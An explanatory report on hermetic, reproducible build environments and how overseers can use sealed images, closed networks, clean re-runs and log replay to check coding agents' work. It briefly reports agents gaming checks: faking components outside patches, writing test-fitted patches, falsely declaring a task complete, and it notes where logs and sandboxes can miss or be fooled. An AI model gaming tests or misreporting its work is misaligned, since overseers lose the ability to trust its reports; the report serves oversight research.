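# Hermetic and Reproducible Environments for Overseeing Coding Agents

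## What makes a build environment hermetic or reproducible?

A hermetic environment is a computer workspace in which a process can use only declared inputs, so it cannot read other files or access the open network. A reproducible build gives identical output, byte for byte, when anyone repeats it from the same source, environment and instructions. Software engineers developed both ideas to make ordinary programs easier to maintain and harder to tamper with. The ideas are now also relevant to coding agents, which are AI models that work in a loop, reading and editing code, running commands and seeing the results. An agent can work for a long time with little supervision, and someone then has to judge what it did.

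### One small program

Suppose a program called `greet` has twenty lines, written in the language Rust, that print a greeting in colour. Those lines are its source code, which people can read and change. A computer cannot run source code directly, so another program, the compiler, translates it into machine instructions. Programmers call the whole process of turning source code into a runnable file a build, and they call the resulting file an artifact. Few people could tell what an artifact will do by looking at it. Reproducible Builds (2026) points out that anyone may inspect the source code of free software, but almost all users receive the compiled artifact. The Reproducible Builds project exists to let outsiders check that nobody secretly added anything between the source code and the artifact.

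The code that handles colour in `greet` comes from a library, a package of code written by someone else, and that library uses two more. These libraries are dependencies. The dependency closure is everything the build needs, including whatever the dependencies need. A package manager (Rust's is Cargo) downloads the packages from a registry, a central server where developers share code. The programmer lists only the direct dependencies, and often allows a range of versions, such as any version from 2.0 up to 3.0. Two people who build `greet` a month apart may therefore get different versions of the libraries.

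A lockfile closes that gap. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a file that the package manager generates to record the exact version it chose for every direct and indirect dependency. In the paper's example, the developers of Modelina, a JavaScript project, asked for version 11.1.0 of a parsing library or any later compatible version. The lockfile records that they got 11.1.1, along with the download address and a digest, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. If the registry later serves different bytes under the same version number, the digest will not match and the package manager can refuse them. Strictly, pinning a dependency means specifying both its exact version and its digest, but many developers use the word for specifying an exact version alone.

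Cargo's lockfile covers only Rust packages, not the compiler or the operating system's libraries. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann judge lockfiles insufficient for any project that draws on more than one package ecosystem in *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024). A common remedy is to ship the whole workspace as a container image, a stored filesystem from which identical containers can start. A container is an isolated environment with its own files, network and list of running processes, and it shares only the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host. Docker, a widely used tool, builds images from a recipe called a Dockerfile, and each finished image has a digest too. For `greet`, the Dockerfile would need about five lines to start from an image that contains Rust, copy in the source, run Cargo, and so on.

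### Four properties that people confuse

A developer who calls `greet` reproducible could mean several things. The inputs may be pinned. The build may run in isolation, so it can't use anything undeclared. The environment may be repeatable, which Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann divide into repeatable in space (a colleague can set up the same components on another machine) and in time (someone can still do so years later). Or the output may be repeatable, meaning the build produces the same bytes each time. A build can have any one of these properties without having all the others.

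Suppose `greet` also prints the date it was built. Even if its developer pins every package and the compiler and cuts off network access, builds on Monday and Tuesday will produce different files, because each file contains its build date. C has a built-in macro, `__DATE__`, that inserts this date. Zwinger (2026), in *Nix*, lists other causes of differences: the path of the build directory, the order in which the filesystem lists files, and parallel tasks that finish in a different order on a faster processor. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports that between 69% and 91% of packages in one large collection with pinned inputs came out identical, depending on the year, and that 15% of the rest had embedded the date.

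Now suppose instead that the Dockerfile installs the colour library without a version. However isolated the container is, an image rebuilt six months later will contain whatever version the registry offers by then. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) lists such floating versions among the dominant reasons why rebuilt Docker images differ, together with leftover caches and logs. As long as someone stores the original image, everyone who starts from it gets the same environment, even if nobody could rebuild that image from its Dockerfile. But stored images can disappear. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) reports that 2,079 of 3,620 images from 2023 could no longer be retrieved.

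A repeatable environment need not be isolated either. A container can start from the same digest each time and still have network access, which lets a script download whatever version of a dependency is current that day. Repeatable output can also hide a lack of isolation. If the build of `greet` reads a stray settings file on the author's laptop, and that file never changes, every rebuild on the laptop matches, and the first mismatch appears only when someone builds it on another machine.

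Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts. The software's authors or distributors decide what each of these terms covers. The source is usually one revision in version control. The relevant environment usually includes dependencies and their versions, configuration flags, and settings such as the system language. The artifacts are executables, packages or filesystem images, and usually not logs. Anyone can check that artifacts match by comparing their digests. Because the definition takes the environment as given, a build can satisfy it without isolation, provided people set up the environment the same way each time. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* makes a distinction that matters for oversight by calling a reproducible build *verified* only if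 an independent party has actually rebuilt it and obtained matching artifacts.

Weaker standards are enough for some purposes. Malka and colleagues call two environments functionally equivalent if they contain the same components at the same versions, even if their bytes differ. Rebuildability is weaker still and requires only that the recipe still runs to the end.

The meaning of "hermetic" is less settled. Bazel's *Hermeticity* defines a hermetic build system as one that always returns the same output for the same source and configuration, by isolating the build from changes to the host. This definition combines a method, isolation, with a result, identical output, and the date example shows that a build can have one without the other. *Hermeticity & Sandboxing*, a handbook from the consultancy VirtusLab, sets two separate requirements, that the recorded inputs match the real ones and that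 equivalent runs produce the same bytes. The narrower sense, in which a hermetic build uses only its declared inputs, is more useful for oversight because overseers can then ask what a process could have touched without also asking whether its output is reproducible.

### How Bazel, Nix and Guix enforce declared inputs

Bazel is a build tool from Google. Developers declare the input files for each step, and Bazel runs the step in a working directory that contains only known inputs. If the developer of `greet` forgets to declare a file, the compiler will normally not find it and the build will fail. On Linux, a stricter mode also makes the rest of the filesystem read-only, hides other processes, and can block the network. According to Bazel's documentation, this sandboxing rarely slows a Linux build by more than a few percent. The documentation also warns that the sandbox does not hide the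 host machine, so a tool that knows the full path of an outside file can still read it. Where the operating system does not support the strict mode, Bazel silently uses a weaker one unless the developer forbids it.

*On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems* (Zheng, Adams and Hassan, 2024) recorded 150 million file operations while building 70 open-source Bazel projects and found that none was fully hermetic. The median project ran nine tools from the host machine and none that Bazel managed. Defaults explain much of this. Bazel's standard Python rules use the host's interpreter, and only one of the 13 projects that used them had changed that. The Go rules fetch their own tools, and only one of 24 projects had switched to the host's. The test was strict, since using the host's `tar` or `grep` counted as a failure, and such utilities made up 71.9% of the top-level tools that failed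 it. But some builds also used compilers from the host. One project installed its C++ compiler without specifying a version, so the compiler changed between builds.

Nix, a package manager that grew out of Eelco Dolstra's doctoral research, builds each package from a recipe and enforces the dependencies the recipe declares. It turns the recipe into a *derivation*, a file that specifies the build script, settings, source and exact dependencies. Nix computes a hash of all these inputs and puts it in the name of the directory that will hold the result. Changing any declared input sends the result to a different directory, so versions never overwrite each other. During the build, a sandbox limits what the process can see. According to Nix's manual, it can see its dependencies, a temporary build directory, private versions of certain system directories, and any extra paths the machine's administrator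 has configured. The build can't access the outside network unless the recipe states the hash of the downloaded result in advance. Nix checks the download against that hash, and the build fails if they differ.

GNU Guix's *Managing Software the Guix Way* describes a build as a mathematical function whose result depends solely on its inputs. Guix approximates this by running each build in a container where only the explicit inputs are visible. The home directory is set to `/homeless-shelter`, a path that does not exist, which exposes any build script that tries to use it. The build directory has the same name on every machine, so a program can record it without making the result differ between machines.

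The mathematical description is still an ideal, as Zwinger notes that the clock and the kernel version remain visible inside Nix's sandbox. When Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt a six-year-old collection of Nix packages in 2024, very few builds failed, but three failed because their scripts rejected the kernel version or operating system, which the sandbox should have hidden. The GNU Guix manual's chapter on the build environment, *Einrichten der Erstellungsumgebung*, suggests a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, for cases that need control over the date, kernel or processor.

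### A hidden input in Nix

The clock is a well-known leak. *The Nix sandbox is a hidden input*, a July 2026 piece by the programmer Farid Zakaria, describes a subtler one in the sandbox itself. Its example is a recipe with no dependencies that looks for a file called `/truth`. If the file exists, the recipe takes a number from it, and otherwise it uses 4. Then it writes out "2 + 2 =" and the number. An ordinary sandbox contains no such file, so the result is "2 + 2 = 4". Zakaria then changed the machine's configuration so that the sandbox contained the file, with a 5 in it, and built the same recipe again. The result was "2 + 2 = 5", in a directory with the same hash.

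Nix's hash covers the recipe but not the list of extra sandbox paths, which is a setting of the machine. According to MyNixOS, a reference site for Nix options, even turning the sandbox on or off does not change the hashes of recipes. The list can also differ between machines without anyone deliberately changing it, because the default depends on how that copy of Nix was compiled. Two copies with the same version number can therefore differ in whether the sandbox contains a basic command shell.

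That difference had already broken Zakaria's build of OpenJDK, a version of the Java platform, from Guix recipes translated for Nix. Guix's container has no shell at the usual path, and one build script there fails harmlessly. Under Nix the shell was present, so the script ran and the build proceeded differently. Zakaria had by then uploaded the broken result to a cache of finished builds. The hash had not changed because the recipe had not changed, so Nix kept fetching the broken copy from the cache even after Zakaria had found the cause.

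Zakaria objects to including the setting in Nix's hash because people's machines have different versions of the shell at different paths. The same recipe would then get a different hash on each machine, and people could no longer share finished builds. That seems right for Nix as it stands, and it makes the problem more than a bug. Every hermetic environment depends on some layer that its list of inputs leaves out, such as the sandbox settings, the kernel or the processor. Hermeticity is therefore a matter of degree, and calling an environment hermetic is informative only if we also say which inputs it controls and who can change the rest.

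### From builds to coding agents

Every coding agent has a harness, the ordinary software that passes tasks to the model, runs its commands and records them. The overseer is the person, program or other model that must judge what the agent did. The overseer's main evidence is the trajectory, the full record of the run, including its messages, commands and results.

Unlike a compiler, which follows steps set before it starts, an agent chooses each command after seeing the result of the last. Nobody can declare its steps beforehand, but people can fix the environment it works in. The overseer might then do a clean re-run, applying only the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment and testing it there. Or the overseer might attempt a replay, repeating the recorded run from its starting state to see whether the same results follow. The build system can also keep and sign a record of the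 source, tools and steps that produced the software. The record is called provenance, and the signed statement is called an attestation.

People in the field have already considered extending verification from artifacts to records. Reproducible Builds relays a mailing-list message from Colin Winter of Markovian Protocol, who observes that the EU AI Act requires certain events to be logged and the logs kept, but doesn't require that an outsider be able to verify that a log is unaltered. The auditor then has to trust the party under audit. Rebuilding a program removes a similar need to trust whoever compiled it. However, a program with a flaw or backdoor in its source will also build reproducibly, and this limit carries over to agents.

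Isolation also limits what an agent can do. An agent may need to clone a repository, install a package or query a database, and Vercel, which sells sandboxes, warns in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that full disconnection makes many workloads impractical. Between the extremes, an operator can restrict egress, the traffic that leaves the environment, to a few destinations, or supply a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores outside packages for machines without open network access. Each opening restores some of the agent's usefulness but adds an input that the overseer has to account for. The remaining questions are how much of an agent's behaviour pinning, isolation and repeatability expose, and how much useful work they prevent.

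## How would an overseer use such an environment to check a coding agent?

The people who build coding benchmarks have to decide thousands of times whether an agent really fixed a bug, and an overseer can borrow most of their methods. Adding an independent rebuild gives a procedure with seven steps:

1. While online, fetch every package in the dependency closure and pin it.
2. Seal the packages, tools and source code in a container image and note its digest.
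3. Start the agent from that image with the network closed.
4. Record every command and its result.
5. Extract the agent's patch and discard everything else it left behind.
6. Do a clean re-run, using tests that the agent could not touch.
7. Rebuild the finished artifact on an independent machine and compare digests.

Suppose a company's Python program, `billing`, depends on 200 pinned packages. The program should charge a late fee starting the day after an invoice is due. When the due date is the last day of a month, it charges the fee a day early, and the company asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

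### Before the agent starts

According to pip's *Secure installs*, Python's standard installer, pip, does nothing by default to detect tampering with remote files, and installing a package can run code from that package. The list of packages needs digests as well as exact versions, because pinning versions alone still means trusting the download site, as pip's *Repeatable Installs* warns. Once one package in the list has a digest, pip requires one for every package. The overseer then knows which outside code the agent had available, but not whether that code was safe, since a digest only shows that a file is the same one somebody fetched earlier.

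The next step is to put the 200 packages, Python itself, the operating system's libraries and the source of `billing` into one image. A single digest covers all of it, so the overseer can tell whether two runs had the same starting point. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used this approach for a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 consecutive coding requests. They installed dependencies offline from a frozen set of about 3,000 prebuilt Python packages and certified each image by its digest. That certification does not cover a new image built from the same recipe.

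Sealing also involves removing things. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) removed the project's history, caches, credentials and stray patch files, partly so that agents could not find the known fix. The `billing` bug has no fix to hide yet, but its image should still contain no passwords.

All this assumes that whoever built the image was honest and competent. Cuadron and Gupta let a model repair images that failed their acceptance check, and later dropped 32 environments after an audit found that some images contained code that faked test results. The acceptance check ran inside the image under test. Confirming that the known fix passes the tests and an empty patch fails them catches some faults of this kind. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this for all 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. For `billing`, the overseer could write a test for the late-fee bug and confirm that it fails on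 the unchanged code while the older tests pass.

### While the agent works

If the model runs on another company's servers, the closed network needs one opening. Dan and colleagues let the agent's container reach the model's address and nothing else, and they turn off web tools that run outside the container. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) isolates the agent's files but leaves an ordinary network connection open for the model, so only an instruction in the prompt discourages the agent from using it for other things. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* tests the container before each run and does not start the agent if the container can open an outside connection.

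If the network barrier holds, the overseer knows that the agent did not copy its fix from a website during the run and that the company's code went only to the model's provider. However, no lockfile covers what the model learned in training. Cuadron and Gupta gave models the first 40% of code changes from their benchmark and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the changes almost verbatim. The overseer of `billing` therefore cannot rule out that the agent recalled its fix from someone else's code.

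Meanwhile, the harness records the trajectory. In Cuadron and Gupta's runs, the median chain of 20 requests took 182 to 739 model calls, depending on the model, or roughly 9 to 37 per request. If the `billing` agent makes 30 calls, and each runs one command that prints 40 lines, the log has 1,200 lines of output. The overseer can read it to see what the agent tried and in what order.

This assumes that the log matches what happened on the machine. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a logged command does not prove that the corresponding process ran. A tool may also start other processes, change files or use the network without any of this appearing in the agent's log. The paper's prototype records operating-system events separately and links them to the agent's actions where it can. On three test workloads, this recording made programs take 62% to 409% longer. GitHub's *Under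 the hood* (2026) describes a narrower arrangement for the company's own agent workflows, with logs at the firewall, at the proxy that forwards calls to the model, and at the gateway to the agent's tools. These points are outside the agent's container, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its traffic.

### After the agent stops

Only the patch should leave the container. Cuadron and Gupta copy out only the project's git history, the version-control record of changes to its files. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring servers, collects only the kinds of file that each task declares. The harness then tears down the live environment and applies those files to an untouched copy, so a server that the agent started by hand earns no credit.

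In the `billing` container, the agent has left a 14-line patch, some caches, a scratch script and a local settings file that sets the time zone. Git ignores the settings file because developers keep personal preferences there. The patch gives the overseer an exact list of the agent's proposed changes, provided that it includes everything important.

The time-zone file shows why that needs checking. The tests passed in the agent's container, but they fail in a fresh copy of the image because the file is missing. The agent relied on a file that nobody else would have received, an honest mistake that human developers often make. The overseer sends the task back, and the agent's second patch, also 14 lines long, passes. Clean re-runs have also caught less innocent behaviour. Dan and colleagues found a few agents that had faked missing components outside their patches.

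The tests in a clean re-run need protection from the agent. Cuadron and Gupta restore the test files from frozen copies, keep the hidden tests where only an administrator's account can read them, and count a skipped or deleted test as a failure. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), the evaluator starts only after the agent has stopped. An agent's own tests are a poor substitute. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first test that the agent ran and passed in each of 893 runs by one model. Even when the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, 28% of the patches failed them.

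A pass in the clean re-run shows that the patch, applied to a known starting point, produces the behaviour that the tests check. The tests have to work offline, but some don't. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) excluded nine of 500 tasks because their reference tests need the network, and Dan and colleagues reopen the network for grading because 32 of their tasks need downloads. Tests also have to give the same result each time. Cuadron and Gupta dropped four chains whose results varied on an identical image. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends recording every retry, because a system that repeats a test until it passes, without recording the failures, will accept some patches by luck. Jarmak also insists that a pass applies only to the version of the code that was tested, so even a tiny later edit needs its own run.

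The last step is to check the program that customers install. The company's release system builds `billing` from the patched source, and a machine under someone else's control does the same. If the digests match, the overseer has good reason to think that the released program came from the code that people reviewed. OpenSSF adds that several parties can use this method to agree on a correct result and investigate any that deviates. The build must be reproducible, and the machines must also be independent, because two machines that start from the same tampered image can produce the same tampered program. The second builder should therefore assemble its own environment from the pinned list.

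### What the overseer has to read

The table compares two ways of handling the `billing` fix. In one, the agent works with an open network and the company keeps using the same workspace afterwards. In the other, the overseer follows the seven steps. The line counts are those assumed above.

| | Open workspace, kept afterwards | Closed workspace, patch only |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 14 lines | 14 lines |
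| Commands and output | 30 commands, 1,200 lines | Optional reading |
| Installed packages | 200 to compare with the pinned list | One image digest |
| Network traffic | Every connection, in and out | Calls to the model and refused attempts |
| Other files | Everything the agent's account could change | None |

The saving is large, but slightly smaller than the table suggests, because a program can compare 200 packages without anyone reading them one by one. Isolation also doesn't make the packages more trustworthy, so the company still has to decide whether to trust them. It can make that decision once per image and then use the image for many tasks.

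Discarding the container removes any files the agent left behind, even if the agent was online. It can't undo a message the agent sent or a package it published, so the overseer also needs to close the network to prevent those.

The benefit shrinks as patches grow. Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of benchmarks gives 14 patch lines per task for SWE-bench Verified, 170 for SWE-bench Pro and 790 for FeatureBench, where agents build whole features. At 790 lines, reading the patch is most of the reviewer's work. Some of the lines may also be unnecessary. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had passed their tests, and 99.8% of the patches still passed when all those edits were removed. A size limit can help, but the default in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* is 1,024 kilobytes, or about 26,000 lines at 40 characters a line.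 That is low enough to stop a runaway agent but too high to save a reviewer much reading.

Line counts can also mislead. One new line in a dependency list might bring in a package that needs twelve others, so the overseer would have thirteen new packages to consider. Because the network is closed, the agent cannot download them, and if the program needs them, the clean re-run will fail until someone fetches them, pins them and seals a new image. A person therefore has to deal with the new dependency before it can reach the product.

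### When is the patch a complete account?

When the agent stops, its container holds the sealed starting state with the patch applied, plus leftover caches, scratch files, settings and running processes. The agent may also have affected things outside the container. The clean re-run tests only the starting state with the patch applied. So the patch accounts for all of the agent's effects only if the leftovers go no further than the container and the agent had no effects outside it.

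If two runs share a cache directory, residue from the first can change the second, even though neither patch mentions the cached file. *Agent-Warden* (2026) is a system for tracking effects that pass through a saved file and continue later in an unrelated process. Notes are also residue. Jarmak relates a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed an earlier attempt and inherited a task list with most items ticked, although that attempt had changed nothing. The agent ticked the remaining items, also without changing anything, and declared the task complete. Cuadron and Gupta avoid this by starting a new conversation for each request, so that only the repository carries over.

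Jarmak advises keeping the workspace of a failed attempt, because deleting it also deletes the evidence of what went wrong. An overseer can follow this advice and still keep residue out of later runs by not reusing the old workspace.

Outside effects are harder to handle because some tasks require them. GitHub's agent workflows delay them by giving the agent read-only access. After the agent finishes, automatic filters examine the proposed writes before separate jobs carry any out. The overseer can then treat *e* as a second list of proposals to read alongside the patch. If an agent has to change a live database, Jarmak advises reading the result back from the database rather than relying on the agent's report.

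Even the strictest version of this procedure can miss the effects of the agent's message to the person who set the task. If the message recommends changing a setting on the live server and the person does so, the change will not appear in any patch. An overseer who wants a full account has to read the message too.

If the patch is complete, an overseer doesn't need the log to find out what changed, but the log can still show how the agent behaved. For example, the patch doesn't show that the agent tried to reach an outside server and was refused, which the overseer may well want to know. Because the environment is isolated, the overseer can reasonably search or sample the log for such events instead of reading all 1,200 lines.

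### A wrong patch can pass every step

Suppose the second `billing` patch contains a table of month lengths that lists February as having 28 days, even in leap years. The tests cover invoices due on 31 January and 30 April, and they pass. All 200 packages match their digests, the network stayed closed, the log is complete, and two independent builds are identical. But an invoice due on 28 February 2028 will start to incur its late fee on 1 March instead of 29 February. The error is one number in a 14-line patch, and none of the seven steps would find it.

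Incorrect patches often pass tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a stronger set of tests rejects 18.6% of 14,446 agent patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. For *EviACT* (2026), two authors examined 100 passing patches by hand. They judged that 78 were correct and 12 were fitted to the tests without fixing the general problem, and they could not decide about the other 10.

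Even with only 14 lines to read, a reviewer may still miss many of the remaining wrong patches. Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers in roughly the position in which the seven steps put an overseer. Each reviewer had a sealed container pinned by digest, the original code with the patch applied, and the freedom to write and run its own tests. Three Claude models, each at three levels of effort, reviewed the same 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches. By the stronger tests, about 17 in every 100 passing Django patches are wrong, so even the best of these reviewers would accept seven or eight of those 17.

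That estimate may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stronger tests check, so accepting some of them could be defensible. Still, Cuadron and Gupta got a similar result on a different set of tasks, where models judging finished code were right 53% of the time. Neither study tested human reviewers or compared reviews of the same patch with and without isolation. People probably judge 14 lines better when they don't also have to worry about 200 packages and an open network, but these experiments don't establish that.

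An overseer also cannot be sure from the log whether a patch is correct. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found faulty claims by the agent in 96.7% of the runs that solved their task. These runs often succeeded because the agent later corrected itself or never relied on the claim. An overseer who rejected every run with a mistake in its log would therefore reject nearly all the successful ones.

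An accepted mistake also becomes part of the next sealed image. The image's digest would still be valid, and every later agent would start from the same wrong table of months. Cuadron and Gupta found that requests failed about twice as often when they started from code with an undetected error. An agent might also deceive the overseer deliberately, and Cuadron and Gupta concede that no benchmark based on running tests can exclude code that behaves differently on inputs outside the tests.

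### Established practice and inference

Pinning packages by digest and sharing sealed images are ordinary software engineering practices. Closed networks and clean re-runs are established, though not universal, in agent benchmarks. *E2E-SWE* (2026), for example, copies the agent's code into a new container and keeps the network off during work and grading. Dan and colleagues used a clean container for their main results, but in a side experiment comparing harnesses, they graded each run in the container the agent had used. GitHub applies a similar separation in a commercial service by delaying writes. Recording operating-system events and tying them to an agent's actions is still closer to research than to standard practice.

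Free software distributors have long used independent rebuilding, but none of the agent benchmarks described here includes it. The suggestion that an overseer could add it to the end of an agent audit is therefore an inference, though a modest one, because a compiler treats an agent's code the same way as a person's.

Going from grading benchmarks to overseeing real work is a bigger leap, because a benchmark usually takes its hidden tests from developers who have already fixed the bug. The company behind `billing` has no such tests, and if it asks the agent to write them, the same misunderstanding may shape both the patch and the tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a missed mistake. Someone other than the agent has to decide what the program should do in February, and isolation doesn't make that decision easier.

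Edera, which sells isolation for agents, argues in *Your Laptop Is Not a Build System* that the industry should move agents off developers' laptops and into hermetic, isolated systems, as it did with release builds. The analogy is convincing for inputs but weaker for outputs. Two builds of the same source should be identical, so a difference between them reveals a problem. But two agents given the same bug can write different patches that are both correct, and they can also write the same wrong patch.

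## Can an agent's session be replayed exactly?

People use "replay" to mean either running an agent's recorded commands again or giving the model the same task again. Repeating the commands can be exact if the environment is controlled tightly enough, but repeating the model's work usually can't be. Suppose the overseer of `billing` doubts the log of the agent's session. The overseer could start from the same sealed image and run the 30 recorded commands in order, without calling the model. Giving the same model the same bug again would reveal little about the log, because the model might try other commands and write a different patch even if the first log was accurate.

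*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment, because hosted models change. If an experimenter combines a live model with stored tool replies, the model may make a call that it didn't make the first time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that the experimenter then needs a rule for calls that have no stored reply.

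### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical prompts should produce identical answers.

Hosted models often don't return the same text when sent the same request again, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to a combination of rounding and batching. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size, which can depend on how busy the server is, can change the order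 in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then continues from different text.

*Causal Agent Replay* also reports that a model replayed exactly when it ran locally, handled one request at a time, and used a fixed seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" numbers). A company that rents its model from a provider doesn't have that control over how the model runs.

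A replay can still repeat the agent's commands because it uses the model output recorded in the log. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that in regulated software development, the record must explain how each accepted version of the software came from the one before and why it was accepted. They consider whether two runs produce identical model outputs the wrong starting point.

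### Recomputing the results from the actions

Let s₀ be the state of the environment when the agent starts, including every file and running process. Let aₜ be the agent's action at step t, such as a shell command, and let T be the rule that turns one state into the next:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The model is outside T because it only chooses aₜ. If T is deterministic, the same state and action always lead to the same next state and printed result. Then s₀ and a₀ determine s₁, s₁ and a₁ determine s₂, and so on to the end of the session, so anyone with the starting image and the list of actions can recompute every result without trusting whoever kept the log.

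Suppose the `billing` log records that all tests passed when command 22 ran them, but three tests fail in the replay. If T is deterministic and the image is correct, the log is either false or incomplete. Someone may have altered the result, or an earlier command that changed a file may be missing. A web page titled *reproducible agent trajectory* proposes this check for coding agents. It requires that the recorded edits, applied to a known version of the code, reproduce the committed files, and that the recorded shell commands print byte-identical output.

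A matching replay proves less than a mismatch does. If the log omits a command that only read a file, the remaining results will still match. A match also doesn't show whether the agent or someone else ran the commands. To establish who ran them, the overseer needs a record made outside the agent's control.

The equation also leaves something out. A command may read the clock, ask for a random number or download a file, so the next state really depends on a third term, the outside inputs xₜ:

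sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

*Proof of Execution* (2026) proves a replay theorem for agent actions under the explicit assumption that no such input stays hidden. The guarantee excludes any dependency that varies and was not captured. Exact replay therefore requires either keeping xₜ the same in every run or recording it and feeding it back.

### Two ways to handle outside inputs

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that records a program's run and replays it. rr was built because developers at Mozilla were spending so much time debugging the Firefox browser. A program gets nearly all its outside information through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. While recording, rr saves what each call returned. During replay, it skips the call and puts the saved result into the program's memory. A program can also run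 several sequences of instructions, called threads, at the same time. rr runs one thread at a time and uses counters in the processor to repeat each switch between threads at the same point.

*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski et al., 2020) describes DetTrace, which instead gives a program the same inputs on every run. It also intercepts system calls, but it returns standard results that don't depend on the machine or the date. What happens in the container then depends only on its configuration and initial files, so a run can be repeated without a recording.

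| Outside input | How rr handles it | How DetTrace handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Returns the recorded time | Returns a count of how often the process has asked for the time |
| Random numbers | Returns the recorded numbers | Generates numbers from a chosen seed |
| Thread order | Runs one thread at a time and repeats the recorded switches | Runs the threads of each process one at a time |
| File order | Returns the recorded directory listing | Sorts the listing |
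| Network replies | Returns the recorded reply | Allows no outside connections |

As with builds, the order in which a filesystem lists files can change a script's output. On the Reproducible Builds mailing list, Navarro Leija explained that DetTrace has to read the whole directory in advance to sort it.

DetTrace actually runs the commands again and leaves the resulting files behind, so an overseer can use it to rebuild the workspace. rr doesn't repeat filesystem operations during replay, so it reconstructs only what happened inside a program, but it allows much closer inspection. *OmniLink* (2026), a project that tests programs with many threads, used rr to stop at the exact instruction where a suspicious operation began and to examine details missing from the original log. The only behaviour rr could not reproduce was certain effects of how processor cores share memory.

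Both rr and DetTrace assume that programs are cooperative. O'Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that rr can't protect its recording from a malicious program, and Navarro Leija and colleagues found a few processor instructions that DetTrace can't intercept. Neither tool is sufficient alone if the overseer suspects an agent of trying to deceive.

### How often do real sessions replay?

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tried to replay 94 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. They used ordinary containers with no network, and neither rr nor DetTrace. For each session, they started a fresh container from the task's image, ran the recorded commands in order, and compared the printed output and changed files with the record after every step. Before comparing, they masked values they expected to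 vary, such as times, temporary paths and memory addresses. They stopped each replay at the first mismatch.

Of the 94 sessions, 70 replayed to the end. In 22 of the other 24, the first mismatch was in the printed text, such as a random token or the order of items in an unordered collection. In one, it was a difference in the files. Of the 70 that finished, 28 matched without further allowances, 32 matched once the lines were sorted, and 10 matched only when the order of characters was ignored. So at most 28 of the 94 could have met the byte-identical standard.

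About a quarter of these sessions failed to replay although nobody had tampered with them. An overseer who treated every mismatch as evidence of a false log would make many false accusations, so the overseer has to find out what differed. A deterministic container such as DetTrace should remove many of the harmless differences, including random tokens, but nobody seems to have tested it on agents' sessions.

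Some differences also don't show up in the output. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed sessions from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated phone, email and music apps. The sessions came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but its age matters little because the replays didn't call the model again. With the random seed set once at the start, 42 replays matched the recorded output, database changes and test verdict. Resetting the seed before every interaction raised that number to 68.

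Most of the 29 mismatches under the first method were superficial. In 25 sessions, the printed text differed only in the expiry time of a login token, and 24 of those ended with the right database and verdict. In the other four, the output and verdict matched but the phone app's database contained different data, which an overseer who compared only the output would have missed.

In one session, even the database contents were the same under both replay methods. Liu and Lu then sent the same password-reset request to both copies. The responses were identical, but the copies stored different data because their random number generators had reached different points. The generator's position is part of sₜ, although it can't be seen in the output or the database. Anyone who claims an exact replay should therefore say what they compared.

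### Replaying part of a session with new code

Developers also use recordings to test a fix. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input and output each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. In a full replay, the tool returns every saved output and calls no model. In a "cut-point replay", the developer picks some steps to run live with new code, and the rest come from the recording.

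In one of their examples, an agent receives a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. The trading tool treats the figure as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the tool and replays the incident. The model's original instruction comes from the recording, while the new version of the tool runs live and blocks the sale. In terms of the equation, the test keeps the recorded action and changes T. If the tool's result also came from the recording, the new code would never run, and the test would fail whether or not the repair worked.

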